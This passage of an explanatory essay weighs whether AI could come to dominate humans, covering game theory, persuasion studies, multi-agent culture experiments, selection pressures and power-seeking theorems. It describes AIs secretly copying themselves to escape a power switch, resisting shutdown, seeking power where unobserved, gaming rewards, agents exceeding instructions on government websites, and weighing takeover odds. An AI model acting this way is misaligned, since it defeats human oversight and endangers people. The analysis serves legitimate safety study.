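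The same game is called "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other with no sensible choice but to swerve. During the Cold War, some people used this reasoning to argue for automatic nuclear retaliation, because an enemy might doubt that a human would fire back when doing so could no longer gain anything. Humans might try something similar with AI, for example by building a data centre that cuts its own power unless several people regularly confirm that all is well.

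A commitment works only if the other side sees it, believes it and has not already made one of its own. If both players commit to fight, both lose. Suppose the brilliant player thinks its rival is truly committed to fight with probability *q*, and otherwise expects it to back down. Fighting is then worth 2 − 5*q* on average and backing down is worth 1 − *q*, so the brilliant player should fight if *q* is below one quarter. Greater intelligence may help a player spot a bluff or make its own threats convincing.

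A clever player might also change the payoffs. If the brilliant player reduced its loss from injury from 8 points to 1, a fight would be worth (2 − 1) ÷ 2, or half a point, which is better than the zero points it gets by backing down. The machine's threat would then no longer work. In much the same way, humans could no longer rely on the power switch as a threat against an AI that had secretly copied itself to another data centre.

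### Moves the weaker side cannot foresee

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to change the game in ways like this, and in ways that nobody has thought of. The chapter on this subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "We'd Lose", and its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls any attempt to counter or contain such an AI "a dicey affair". Their basic reply to a list of safeguards is that people can guard only against the routes they can imagine. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without knowing how, because a beginner who could predict the grandmaster's moves would play just as well.

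Yudkowsky has long used an air conditioner to illustrate a deeper kind of surprise. An eleventh-century reader could study the complete plans carefully and still not work out the machine's purpose or why it would blow out cold air, because the design relies on a relationship between gas pressure and temperature that nobody knew about then.

Alexander uses a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens to make a related point against Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards. In the joke, a good password protects someone from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which would find another way in. The AI Futures Project concludes that ordinary security measures are suitable against ordinary attackers, but that people who face a far stronger opponent should make sure it doesn't want to hurt them.

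The argument is more convincing in fields where humans still have a lot to learn. People have worked out every possible game of noughts and crosses, and a player who makes no mistakes can always draw, so even a superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child. But people regularly discover new things in biology, computer security and human psychology, so a better mind would probably find methods that humans have missed, though it might lack the time or access to use them.

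Luuk considers the claim that every complex system has a flaw and that a superintelligence will find it. He accepts that, if this were true, no attempt to restrict an AI's control could work in the end, and people would have to rely on its goals. But he argues that the AI would have to find the flaw, get the information and access to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do this would depend on the system. The claim that an AI would find an unforeseen route is also very hard to test, because its defenders can always say that nobody can describe the decisive move. According to Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the questions they leave open include whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

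### Evidence on persuasion and paid work

A controlled study from 2025, cited in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, provides some evidence on how well AI turns ability into influence over people. OpenAI's GPT-4 debated people one on one, and when it could tailor its arguments to the individual, it was more persuasive than humans most of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models are much more capable. But the study does not show that AI is better than trained persuaders, the group Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about.

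Winning a debate is also different from getting people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people in persuasion tests often have little or nothing to lose. In one test, people could give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often donate willingly. Someone who would donate might still refuse to give an AI the password to a power station. Such tests also don't show what happens when several people must agree before anyone can act, the safeguard Luuk recommends against manipulation.

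The 2026 reply answers that people have already linked chatbots to several suicides, including that of a Belgian man who had talked to one for weeks. Such cases suggest that AI may influence some vulnerable people in harmful ways, but they don't show that an AI can reliably get a particular person to do a particular thing, as it would need to do to gain power. But an AI seeking power might not need to change public opinion if it could win over a few people in important positions.

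AI can also gain influence without trying to persuade anyone, because people choose to rely on it. In 2025 Alexander cited surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to count hours, and note that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up at most 3.5% of working time. Alexander replies that time is a poor measure, since one short session could settle an important policy. Neither figure measures control, because a doctor who asks an AI for advice can still ignore it.

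Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people who take the bar exam, the test for American lawyers. But the exam mostly rewards knowledge of the law, and much of a lawyer's work, such as preparing a legal filing, has no single correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that when researchers had professionals use AI for realistic work, the benefit was typically modest. Programming has changed quickly since then. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reported a year later that some companies wrote very little code by hand, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had written about 90% of its own code.

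An AI might do well in exams and still be poor at choosing which idea to pursue. In Luuk's terms, this would lower β, because a researcher who can't recognise the better idea will often test the wrong one. Developers may be able to correct this weakness in later models. But even excellent work for an employer is limited evidence about control, because nobody is trying to stop a programming tool from writing code, and the same system might do much worse against determined opposition.

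## If culture made humans powerful, would it favour AI even more?

Someone who worries about AI can accept that humans owe their power mainly to culture and still expect AI to overtake them. If people became powerful by learning from one another, AI might become more powerful still, because it could learn from others faster and on a larger scale. Developers already train AI models on a large share of what humans have written, and they can copy a trained model, with all its skills, like any other computer file.

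Human learning is very slow compared with copying an AI. Henrich told Patel that men in foraging societies reach their physical peak in their early twenties but hunt best between about 36 and 40, because they have so much to learn about animals and their tracks. At 18 they can't yet feed themselves. When a great hunter dies, a younger one needs decades to acquire the same knowledge. An AI that had learned a skill could have a thousand equally skilled copies the same day.

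Carlsmith pointed out that AIs could form groups and build technology too, and compared such groups with companies. A human company can do far more than one person, especially when many people can work on parts of a task at once. But human abilities limit what it can do, and human values guide it in important ways. Neither would necessarily be true of a company made up entirely of AIs.

### Copies that learn from one another

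In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo expected superintelligence to arrive as a group, which he called a collective AGI. Training an AI usually costs far more than running it, so a developer that could afford to train one AGI could probably afford to run many copies. An extra copy has no abilities that the original lacks, but many copies can split a hard problem into easier parts. They could also learn from one another's discoveries and help design better training for their successors.

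Ngo credited learning from others with the rise of civilisation over the last ten thousand years, and saw little reason to think humans had reached the peak of this ability. He suggested that an AI's advantage over a human in such learning could be much larger than a human's over a chimpanzee. He accepted that a group of AIs might have trouble coordinating, but expected AIs to surpass humans at the necessary skills, such as using language and working out what others think. In *AGIs as collectives*, he added that developers might face a trade-off between training smarter individuals and running more copies that learn to cooperate on a larger scale.

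In Henrich's model of Tasmania, most learners end up worse than the expert they copy, and the best of them becomes the next generation's expert. With 800 learners and a skill that is hard to copy (an α/β of 9), average skill falls by about 1.7β per generation. A group of AIs could use exact copying to save the original expert. If 800 altered copies all turned out worse, the group could delete them and go back to the original.

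Any one copy has about a 1 in 8,100 chance of beating the expert, since e⁻⁹ is about 1/8,100. The chance that at least one of 800 copies does so is

$$1 - e^{-800\,e^{-9}} \approx 0.09$$

The group would keep the better copy, so a skill that humans were slowly losing would instead improve about once every eleven generations. This works only if the copies differ, because if they were all identical, the skill would stay at the same level.

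### What Henrich told Patel

Patel put the case for AI to Henrich in their 2025 interview. He imagined future AIs that could do anything a person can do on a computer. They could copy everything they knew, send one another their internal states without putting them into words, and become as numerous as the available computers allowed. If larger and better connected populations produce more know-how, as Henrich believes, such AIs should produce an enormous amount. Patel said that humans, compared with them, would be like the isolated people of Tasmania.

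His most concrete example was a company. Successful companies often decline as people leave, and nobody knows how to make another SpaceX. If all the staff were AIs, the owner could save a snapshot of the company at its best, make a thousand copies and set each to work on a different engineering problem.

Henrich agreed that AI had great potential to expand the collective brain, though he said he had no strong opinions about it. He was unsure where new ideas would come from. Researchers who tracked people's phones in Silicon Valley found that companies cited each other's patents more often when their employees went to the same coffee shops, which suggests that chance meetings matter. Many innovations also began when someone made a mistake in copying something and improved it. Patel replied that AIs could in effect meet everyone at once, and that their tendency to make things up might be a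 source of creativity. Henrich accepted that someone might find a way to harness that tendency.

He also worried that a system of AIs could become too uniform. Wars, pandemics, bad weather and economic crises constantly disturb human societies, bringing new information and new problems. An exact copy of a company might fail ten years later because conditions had changed. He said that keeping many different versions would solve this.

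Uniformity could be a serious weakness even without such shocks. If each of 1,000 independent researchers has a 1% chance of noticing a mistake, at least one almost certainly will, but 1,000 copies of one model with the same blind spot may all miss it.

Another of Henrich's doubts is less convincing. He has argued that the marriage rules of one branch of Christianity broke European families into small households, with large and lasting effects on society, and he was not sure that an AI would have thought of those rules. But by his own account, no human planned the change either. Societies stumbled on the rules, and the benefits took centuries to appear. A large and varied population of AIs might stumble on useful rules in the same way, and could try many more of them.

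### Do AI agents build on one another's work?

Researchers have begun to test some of these ideas on groups of agents that run on language models. *TerraLingua* (2026), a project of Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, placed 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, where they had to find food to survive. They could send messages, give or steal energy, reproduce, and leave short texts for others to read, change or destroy. No agent could live longer than 100 time steps, and each run lasted 3,000 steps unless every agent died sooner. The researchers ran each version five times and used other language models to judge which texts drew on earlier ones.

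| Version | Average length of run, in steps | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with scarce food | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents cannot read existing texts | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Agents can see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Agents can see their last 20 steps and have plenty of food | 419 | 3.7 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

In the standard version, agents wrote long chains of texts, each drawing on the one before. The longest chain in a run averaged 175 texts. In one case, notes about first meetings gradually led to a detailed plan for sharing energy. When agents couldn't read earlier texts, the chains stayed short and the agents helped one another less. This is some evidence that AI agents can accumulate a culture, although the judging model classified most of the texts as containing nothing new.

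The experiment is weaker evidence that the agents' culture made them more capable. The populations that could not read earlier texts survived longest, probably because each agent had less to process, whereas the Netsilik would have died without the knowledge they had inherited. The agents told to be creative wrote the most and died out first, because they neglected to look for food. Five runs are also too few to rule out chance for the smaller differences, and the agents used a fairly small model.

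The model never changed during a run, so the agents had to use words to pass on what they had learned, as people do. They could not share it directly in the way Patel imagined.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, studied inheritance among twenty agents that solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents all ran the same Claude model and differed only in their prompts, or written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place, using an altered copy of a successful agent's prompt. The agents never learned how the market paid them or whether their answers were right, so they could not have understood why they succeeded.

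One market paid agents 100 units for every answer but charged them 500 for each wrong one, so an agent had to be right more than 80% of the time to profit. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market ignored mistakes but charged one unit for each token (a short piece of text) an agent produced. Agents that wrote less took over, and because they also worked through fewer steps, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In a comparison with no payments, where the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise may have been due to chance, but it suggests that rewriting the prompts could explain part of the improvement in the first market.

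Accumulated changes therefore made the agents much better or much worse at arithmetic, depending on what the researchers rewarded. The agents also became less varied, as Henrich worried would happen. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for text, all the remaining agents had inherited their prompts from a single founder within 25 rounds.

### Do they cooperate?

A group of AIs could have excellent know-how and still accomplish little if its members worked against one another. In a 2024 experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues describe, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game about giving for ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived and passed advice on to newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those running GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those running Gemini 1.5.

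In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The strategies were aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and they competed in populations of twelve until only one type remained.

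When the types of strategy started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompting style. Neutral strategies, which also usually cooperated, won most often in the other two. When eight of the twelve players started as aggressive and a tenth of moves went wrong at random, aggressive strategies won up to 77% of the time, only modestly more than the 67% expected by chance from their starting numbers.

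*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found much less cooperation in large groups. The study simulated 512 people whose AI assistants played games on their behalf. Each person used one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. People tended to copy others whose assistants earned more. The table shows how well the groups were doing after 2,000 generations, from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

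| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Paying to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that can run out | 91% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, more than 80% of people ended up with selfish assistants. The rules of the first game explain much of its result. The game doubles every contribution and shares it equally, so a contributor gets back half of what it puts in when the group has four members, but only about 3% when it has 64. The assistants also didn't know who the others were and couldn't talk to them. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes simulations where agents formed judgements of one another, and selfish agents did badly in every setting.

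Copies all working for one company could identify and communicate with one another, so they would probably cooperate better than the assistants Willis and colleagues simulated. That study is more relevant to AIs that serve rival users. Such AIs might collectively do a lot of damage, but they would hardly be acting as a second species.

### Ten thousand agents

In September 2026 a far larger group of agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years no one had settled whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can if a smooth outside force is allowed to act on the fluid, along with a version that a computer can check. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*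 (2026) reports that the work took about 10,000 agents 88 hours. If they all ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person.

Such numbers weaken one of Grace's objections. She wrote in 2022 that people who expect a single clever AI to transform technology are confusing what a person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, and it took years even after John von Neumann, one of the cleverest mathematicians of his time, joined. But if developers can run thousands of copies of an AI, the copies together are more like a society than like a single clever person.

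Grace also allowed for an exception. If the best mathematicians can solve problems up to difficulty 9, society as a whole can't solve one of difficulty 10. The first AI to solve one has surpassed everyone at that task, even if it is only slightly better than the best human. The Navier–Stokes problem is a good example. The agents may have succeeded mainly because the model they ran was so good, so it is hard to know how much their number contributed.

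OpenAI, not the agents, chose the fluids problem. It also built the model, supplied the computers and published the result. The agents may also have drawn on recent human work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reported that researchers at New York University and Anthropic had complained that OpenAI used leaked details of their research. OpenAI denies having seen their work.

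### Could people with machines keep up?

Like Narayanan and Kapoor after her, Grace compared AI with people who use AI. She argued that AI agents, which pursue goals, might never get far ahead of people with AI tools, which carry out a task and leave a person to decide what to do next. An agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. If every new ability also becomes available as a tool, people can use it without handing over their goals to an agent.

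Grace thought agents might still have some advantages. Developers might find that they can't build an equally capable tool without producing an agent. An agent can also take the final goal into account at every step, while a tool that does one part of a job has no information about that goal. And using a tool takes effort, such as fetching a calculator to do a sum. She expected this effort to matter mainly for quick, unimportant tasks, since a person making a large financial decision will readily fetch a calculator. If so, people with tools might do most of the large, important work, such as advanced science.

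Agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof, which is advanced science. Grace's reasoning seems to overlook how many small decisions a large task can contain. Suppose each of the 10,000 agents had made one decision an hour that needed five minutes of a person's attention. More than 800 people would have had to check decisions around the clock to keep up. Using fewer people would have made the work much slower, and a company in a race might not accept the delay.

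Grace also thought that employers might prefer people with tools to AI agents because they don't trust the agents. If employers can't tell what an agent's values are, they may choose a slower method that they understand better. Trust matters less in mathematics than almost anywhere else, because a computer can check a proof no matter who wrote it. Nobody can check a business plan or a military strategy in that way, so success in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon people will leave such work to agents.

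### A new threshold, or only more speed?

Vinding's point that a species can start cumulative culture only once also applies to groups of AIs. Humans already have a growing stock of know-how, which gorillas lacked when humans began to displace them, and AIs would be adding to it. Patel suggested that AIs might make a leap as large as the one that separated humans from other primates, but copying and fast communication improve on humans' existing ability to share knowledge, so the advantage might be only one of speed.

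Speed could still be enough. The Dorset had cumulative culture too, but the better-connected Inuit replaced them in the Arctic before they could put the Inuit's knowledge to use. Henrich told Patel that the Dorset had probably once had better technology, but that they spread out, lost contact with one another and began to lose it. So a group that already has culture can lose to one that is better at creating and keeping know-how, without the winner crossing any new threshold.

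Humans might be able to benefit from AI's discoveries. Grace expected AIs that were only moderately better than people to add to the common stock of knowledge instead of building a separate one. A household sells its labour and buys medicines and computers that others have made instead of trying to invent its own, and she saw no reason for such an AI to behave differently. Gorillas gained nothing from the invention of the chainsaw, but people can take a drug that AI discovers.

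But people benefit only from discoveries that their owners share or sell. OpenAI published its proof, but the system that found it was internal. Much more capable AIs with their own goals might also have reasons to keep discoveries to themselves, and Grace's comparison with a household would then no longer hold.

AI's access to human knowledge is incomplete too. Grace noted that people learn a great deal by copying habits and using things that others have made. A factory depends on knowledge that even its owner may never have seen written down. No text contains everything a Netsilik woman knew about sewing boots, although an AI with a suitable body or a human helper could presumably learn some of it.

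### Who owns and connects the agents?

If culture explains human power, a high test score for one AI model is weak evidence that AI could dominate humans. It matters more how many copies are running, what they can learn from one another, and who assigns their tasks and keeps the proceeds. The number of copies could matter even without culture, as Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued.

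Grace pointed out that what people can get from society depends on their place in it, including whether they have a job, legal rights and others who listen to them. A genius today lives much like anyone else, because both buy from the same stock of technology. An AI normally receives no wages, so its valuable work enriches its owner. It might gain a little influence, for example by writing advertisements that also served its own ends, but it would have no money or legal standing unless people granted them or it found a way to take them.

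Ten thousand obedient agents could therefore make a company or government much more powerful without making AI dominant. Henrich told Patel that humans have the "big advantage of having stuff they care about", and that AI was still a tool for inventing what people want. This reasonably described the Navier–Stokes agents, which worked on the problem OpenAI gave them. The description would no longer hold if agents began to choose their own problems, or if their owners approved every proposal because the owners could no longer judge them.

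People could also limit what a group of agents can do by restricting the links between them. In *TerraLingua*, agents that couldn't read earlier texts built far less on one another's work. A company could keep teams of agents apart, or let them share only finished results. Ngo thought collective AGIs might be safer than a single one partly because people could use them in more constrained ways. But such limits would slow the discoveries a company runs so many agents to make, and a competitor that let its agents share everything might get ahead.

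## Does the comparison hold when one side has built the other?

People can do many things to AI that gorillas could never do to humans, such as keeping AI agents apart. People also design, train, test and own AI systems and supply their energy, while gorillas did none of this for the humans who took their forests. These five differences all favour humans, but humans cannot count on any of them.

### What gorillas never had

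Design gives people less control than it used to. Engineers wrote Deep Blue's rules, so they could read and change them. Developers of today's models choose the general structure and the training data, but training then sets billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety observes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that researchers who once talked about designing AIs now talk about "steering" them. Developers can still decide how large a model to build, and whether it may act on the internet or only answer questions. But customers pay more for an AI that can act, so a company that limits its AI to answering questions may lose business.

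Training is a larger advantage. Natural selection did not shape humans to suit gorillas, whereas developers can reward an AI for being helpful and penalise it for causing harm. The AI may still learn something other than what they intended. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes a system that researchers wanted to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick, and it stood the brick on end instead. Another system learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Penalties can also backfire. Gaining power often helps an AI get results that developers reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that if developers punish the attempts they notice, the AI could learn to seek power where nobody is watching.

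Testing lets people look for such problems before an AI can do much damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave its own staff a model for long tasks. The model failed in ways earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Caution worked here, but passing a set of tests is weak evidence about failures that nobody thought to test for. Developers can also read a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem, but Fortune (2026) notes research showing that this text does not always reflect the model's real goals.

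An AI's owners have the ability and the legal right to copy, alter or delete it whenever they like. But that right is of little use if exercising it would do them too much harm. Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI runs its advertising for a year without needing correction. The company stops checking the work, and later gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire staff. By then, switching it off might ruin the company.

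AI also runs on electricity and chips that people supply, so people can stop it. For example, OpenAI halted the training of its latest models in September 2026 after finding that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the second halt in three months and that the company expected to "hit pause" again. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that more safeguards were in place.

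Gorillas never had the option of halting human evolution until they felt safe. But OpenAI's pause came some time after the incidents, which dated from the summer. Nobody has reported that the models resisted, so the pause is good evidence only that people can stop an AI that does not resist. Competition could make even this harder, since a company can pause alone but has less reason to if its rivals carry on. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, but President Trump said that week that the United States was leading China and would not be "putting on brakes".

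### Would an AI want to dominate?

An AI that could get past all these barriers would still need a reason to try. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun argued that it would have none. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together among the primates from which humans evolved. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or claws, that helps an animal get what it wants but doesn't determine what it wants. Animals try to survive because natural selection eliminated those that did not. AI never went through this process, so its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

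Zador and LeCun drew part of their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans mostly live alone, and only the males occasionally fight. Zador and LeCun concluded that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, but two species are too few to establish that. They also remarked that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest, which fits the Swedish records of politicians and chief executives fairly well.

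Zador and LeCun are probably right that a wish to dominate doesn't come automatically with intelligence, but one group can dominate another without any such wish. The loggers and farmers who pushed gorillas out of their forests wanted timber and land, and had no particular desire to rule over gorillas. An AI with no urge to dominate could likewise override people's wishes if they stood in the way of another goal.

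An AI could also get the urge to dominate from people. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (2023) accepts that AI may have no such desire, but points out that humans do and could bring it to any partnership with machines. Zador and LeCun partly allowed for this. They thought armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight a world war, but expected the robots to remain under human command.

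### Wild evolution or domestication?

Hendrycks argues that AI is still subject to natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for it: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires genes. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies copy the ones that do best, so Hendrycks thinks AI meets all three.

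He expects the process to favour selfish AIs, meaning ones whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. An AI whose only rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. An AI that is hard to remove because it has become embedded in its owner's daily business is also likely to last longer than one that is easy to switch off.

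Suppose, for example, that a tenth of the AI systems in use are awkward to remove. In each round of replacement, owners retire 20% of the ordinary systems but only 10% of the awkward ones, and fill the gaps with copies of those that remain. Each round then multiplies the odds that a given system is awkward by 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125. After 20 rounds the odds have risen from 1:9 to about 1.17:1, so 54% of the systems are awkward to remove, even if none of them wants to survive.

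In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet many breeds became the opposite of selfish because breeders favoured gentle, obedient dogs and killed aggressive ones or stopped them from breeding. Selection tends to produce selfish animals when it is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses which animals reproduce. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He defines it broadly enough to include breeding, but his conclusion follows only if selection is blind.

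Boudry and Friederich test for domestication by asking who controls reproduction. Most dogs pass this test, but house cats are only partly domestic because the great majority choose their own mates. They consider AI domestic so far because people decided which models to develop, release and retire. GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

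In the calculation above, such decisions can reverse the trend. Suppose owners also look for awkward systems, and each round they remove a share *c* of those that would otherwise have survived. The odds now change by a factor of

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-c)}{0.8}$$

This is less than 1 whenever *c* is more than one ninth. If owners catch one awkward system in five, such systems become rarer every round. If they catch only one in twenty, the systems still spread, but more slowly than they would otherwise. The outcome depends on how well people can recognise the trait and how much they want to get rid of it.

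Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people bred some dogs to fight, and an army might select AIs for how well they kill. An AI that understood the selection process might also hide its selfish tendencies, though Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes it already has them. Their reply is a fair objection to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but it is little reassurance, because flawed training could give an AI bad goals even without selection.

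Boudry and Friederich also don't think that commercial competition has to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 and exposed serious failures in the airline's security, legal settlements helped to bankrupt the company. Nuclear power has also become safer under strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is a harder case. Regulators can list the main ways a reactor might fail, but a general AI could do harm in too many ways to list. Engineers also understand reactors far better than neural networks. In this respect AI developers resemble plant breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes found that their potatoes had turned poisonous. Airline passengers also have an unusually strong interest in safety because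 a crash could kill them, whereas much of the harm from a misaligned AI might fall on people who never bought it.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could make AIs as selfish as wild animals if they "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. An AI might also take charge of designing its successors. Claude Code already writes most of its own code, though Anthropic's staff still control its release. Boudry and Friederich see no reason why selection would be blind in this case, because a superintelligent AI could plan each new version. This answers Hendrycks, but the AI's goals would then determine what its successors were like, and those goals might not be the ones its developers intended.

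### Power as a means to other ends

A drive for power could also arise without evolution. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. In Russell's example, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

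Alexander Turner and colleagues set out to prove a version of this in 2021. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In the form that Thorstad gives, an agent's power in a situation *s* is

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}(s) - R(s)\right]$$

*R* is the reward the agent gets in its present situation, and *V*\* is the most it could collect, now and later, if it acted perfectly. The difference is what it can still gain. E is an average over the goals the agent might have. γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

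Turner and colleagues proved that, for most goals, an agent has more power in situations that leave more options open, and that it is usually best to move towards those situations. An agent that shuts down can only stay off. If an agent could end up either shut down or in one of 99 other states, and was equally likely to prefer any of the 100, shutdown would be its favourite only 1% of the time. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

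Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he denies that agents would pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. For a catastrophe to follow, AIs would have to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. This claim is far stronger than the claim that power is useful, and Thorstad thinks it needs a correspondingly strong argument.

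He also objects to inferring what an agent will prefer from a count of its options. Suppose the engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland contains 1,000 states, the same reasoning gives a 1,000 in 1,099 chance, or 91%, that the agent's favourite state is there. It would be foolish to rely on this to contain a dangerous AI, because a sophisticated agent would realise that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. If adding states can't make an agent want to enter Dreamland, the small number of shutdown states is a poor reason to think it would avoid shutdown.

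Turner's counting also treats an AI's goals almost as if they were drawn at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the street, but Thorstad doesn't prefer helping her by luck. His upbringing and capacity for moral learning made the alternatives unlikely, and training might likewise make harmful goals unlikely in an AI. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, as a machine does in one of Russell's examples. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is good evidence that it understood the problem, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when acting on its own. For example, the OpenAI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026 could presumably have explained why they should follow those instructions.

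In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney reached a more mixed conclusion. He considered an agent whose goals are unknown and which always chooses the option with the best average results by its own standards. One position gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and something more. Tarsney proved that the agent is more likely to choose the position with more power. Survival is the simplest example, because a living agent can still do nothing, as a dead one must, but it can also act.

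Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, so neither position includes all the possibilities of the other. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Position B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leaves each of the others at about 8%. The table shows how likely two different agents are to get what they want.

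| What the agent wants | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one particular outcome | 100% | 92% |
| To bring about one particular outcome | 11% | 25% |

The first agent should choose A and the second B, so an outsider who doesn't know the agent's goals can't say which position it would prefer. Tarsney used an example like this to prove that no ranking of all possible positions by power can reliably predict such choices.

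An agent's behaviour is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because such power would help it achieve nearly any goal. The agent would still have to weigh the risk of failure. Suppose a successful takeover would give it everything it wants, scored as 1, and a failed one would leave it with nothing, scored as 0. It should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90% when cooperating with people is worth 0.9 to it, or above 10% when cooperating is worth 0.1.

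So an AI among strong rivals, courts and armies has much less reason to seek power than one that could overcome them all. This makes the human advantages more valuable, because by reducing an AI's chance of success they also reduce its reason to try. Good behaviour in a weak AI is also poor evidence of how a strong one with the same goals would behave, since the weak AI might be cooperating only until it could win. Tarsney leaves open whether developers will find it hard to give AI better goals. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would each happily accept anyone else's suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings.

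### Who has controlled someone cleverer?

At a conference in Las Vegas, Hinton said he expects any smart AI to quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). This alarms him because he thinks less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. The only example he could offer was a baby controlling its mother, so he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts".

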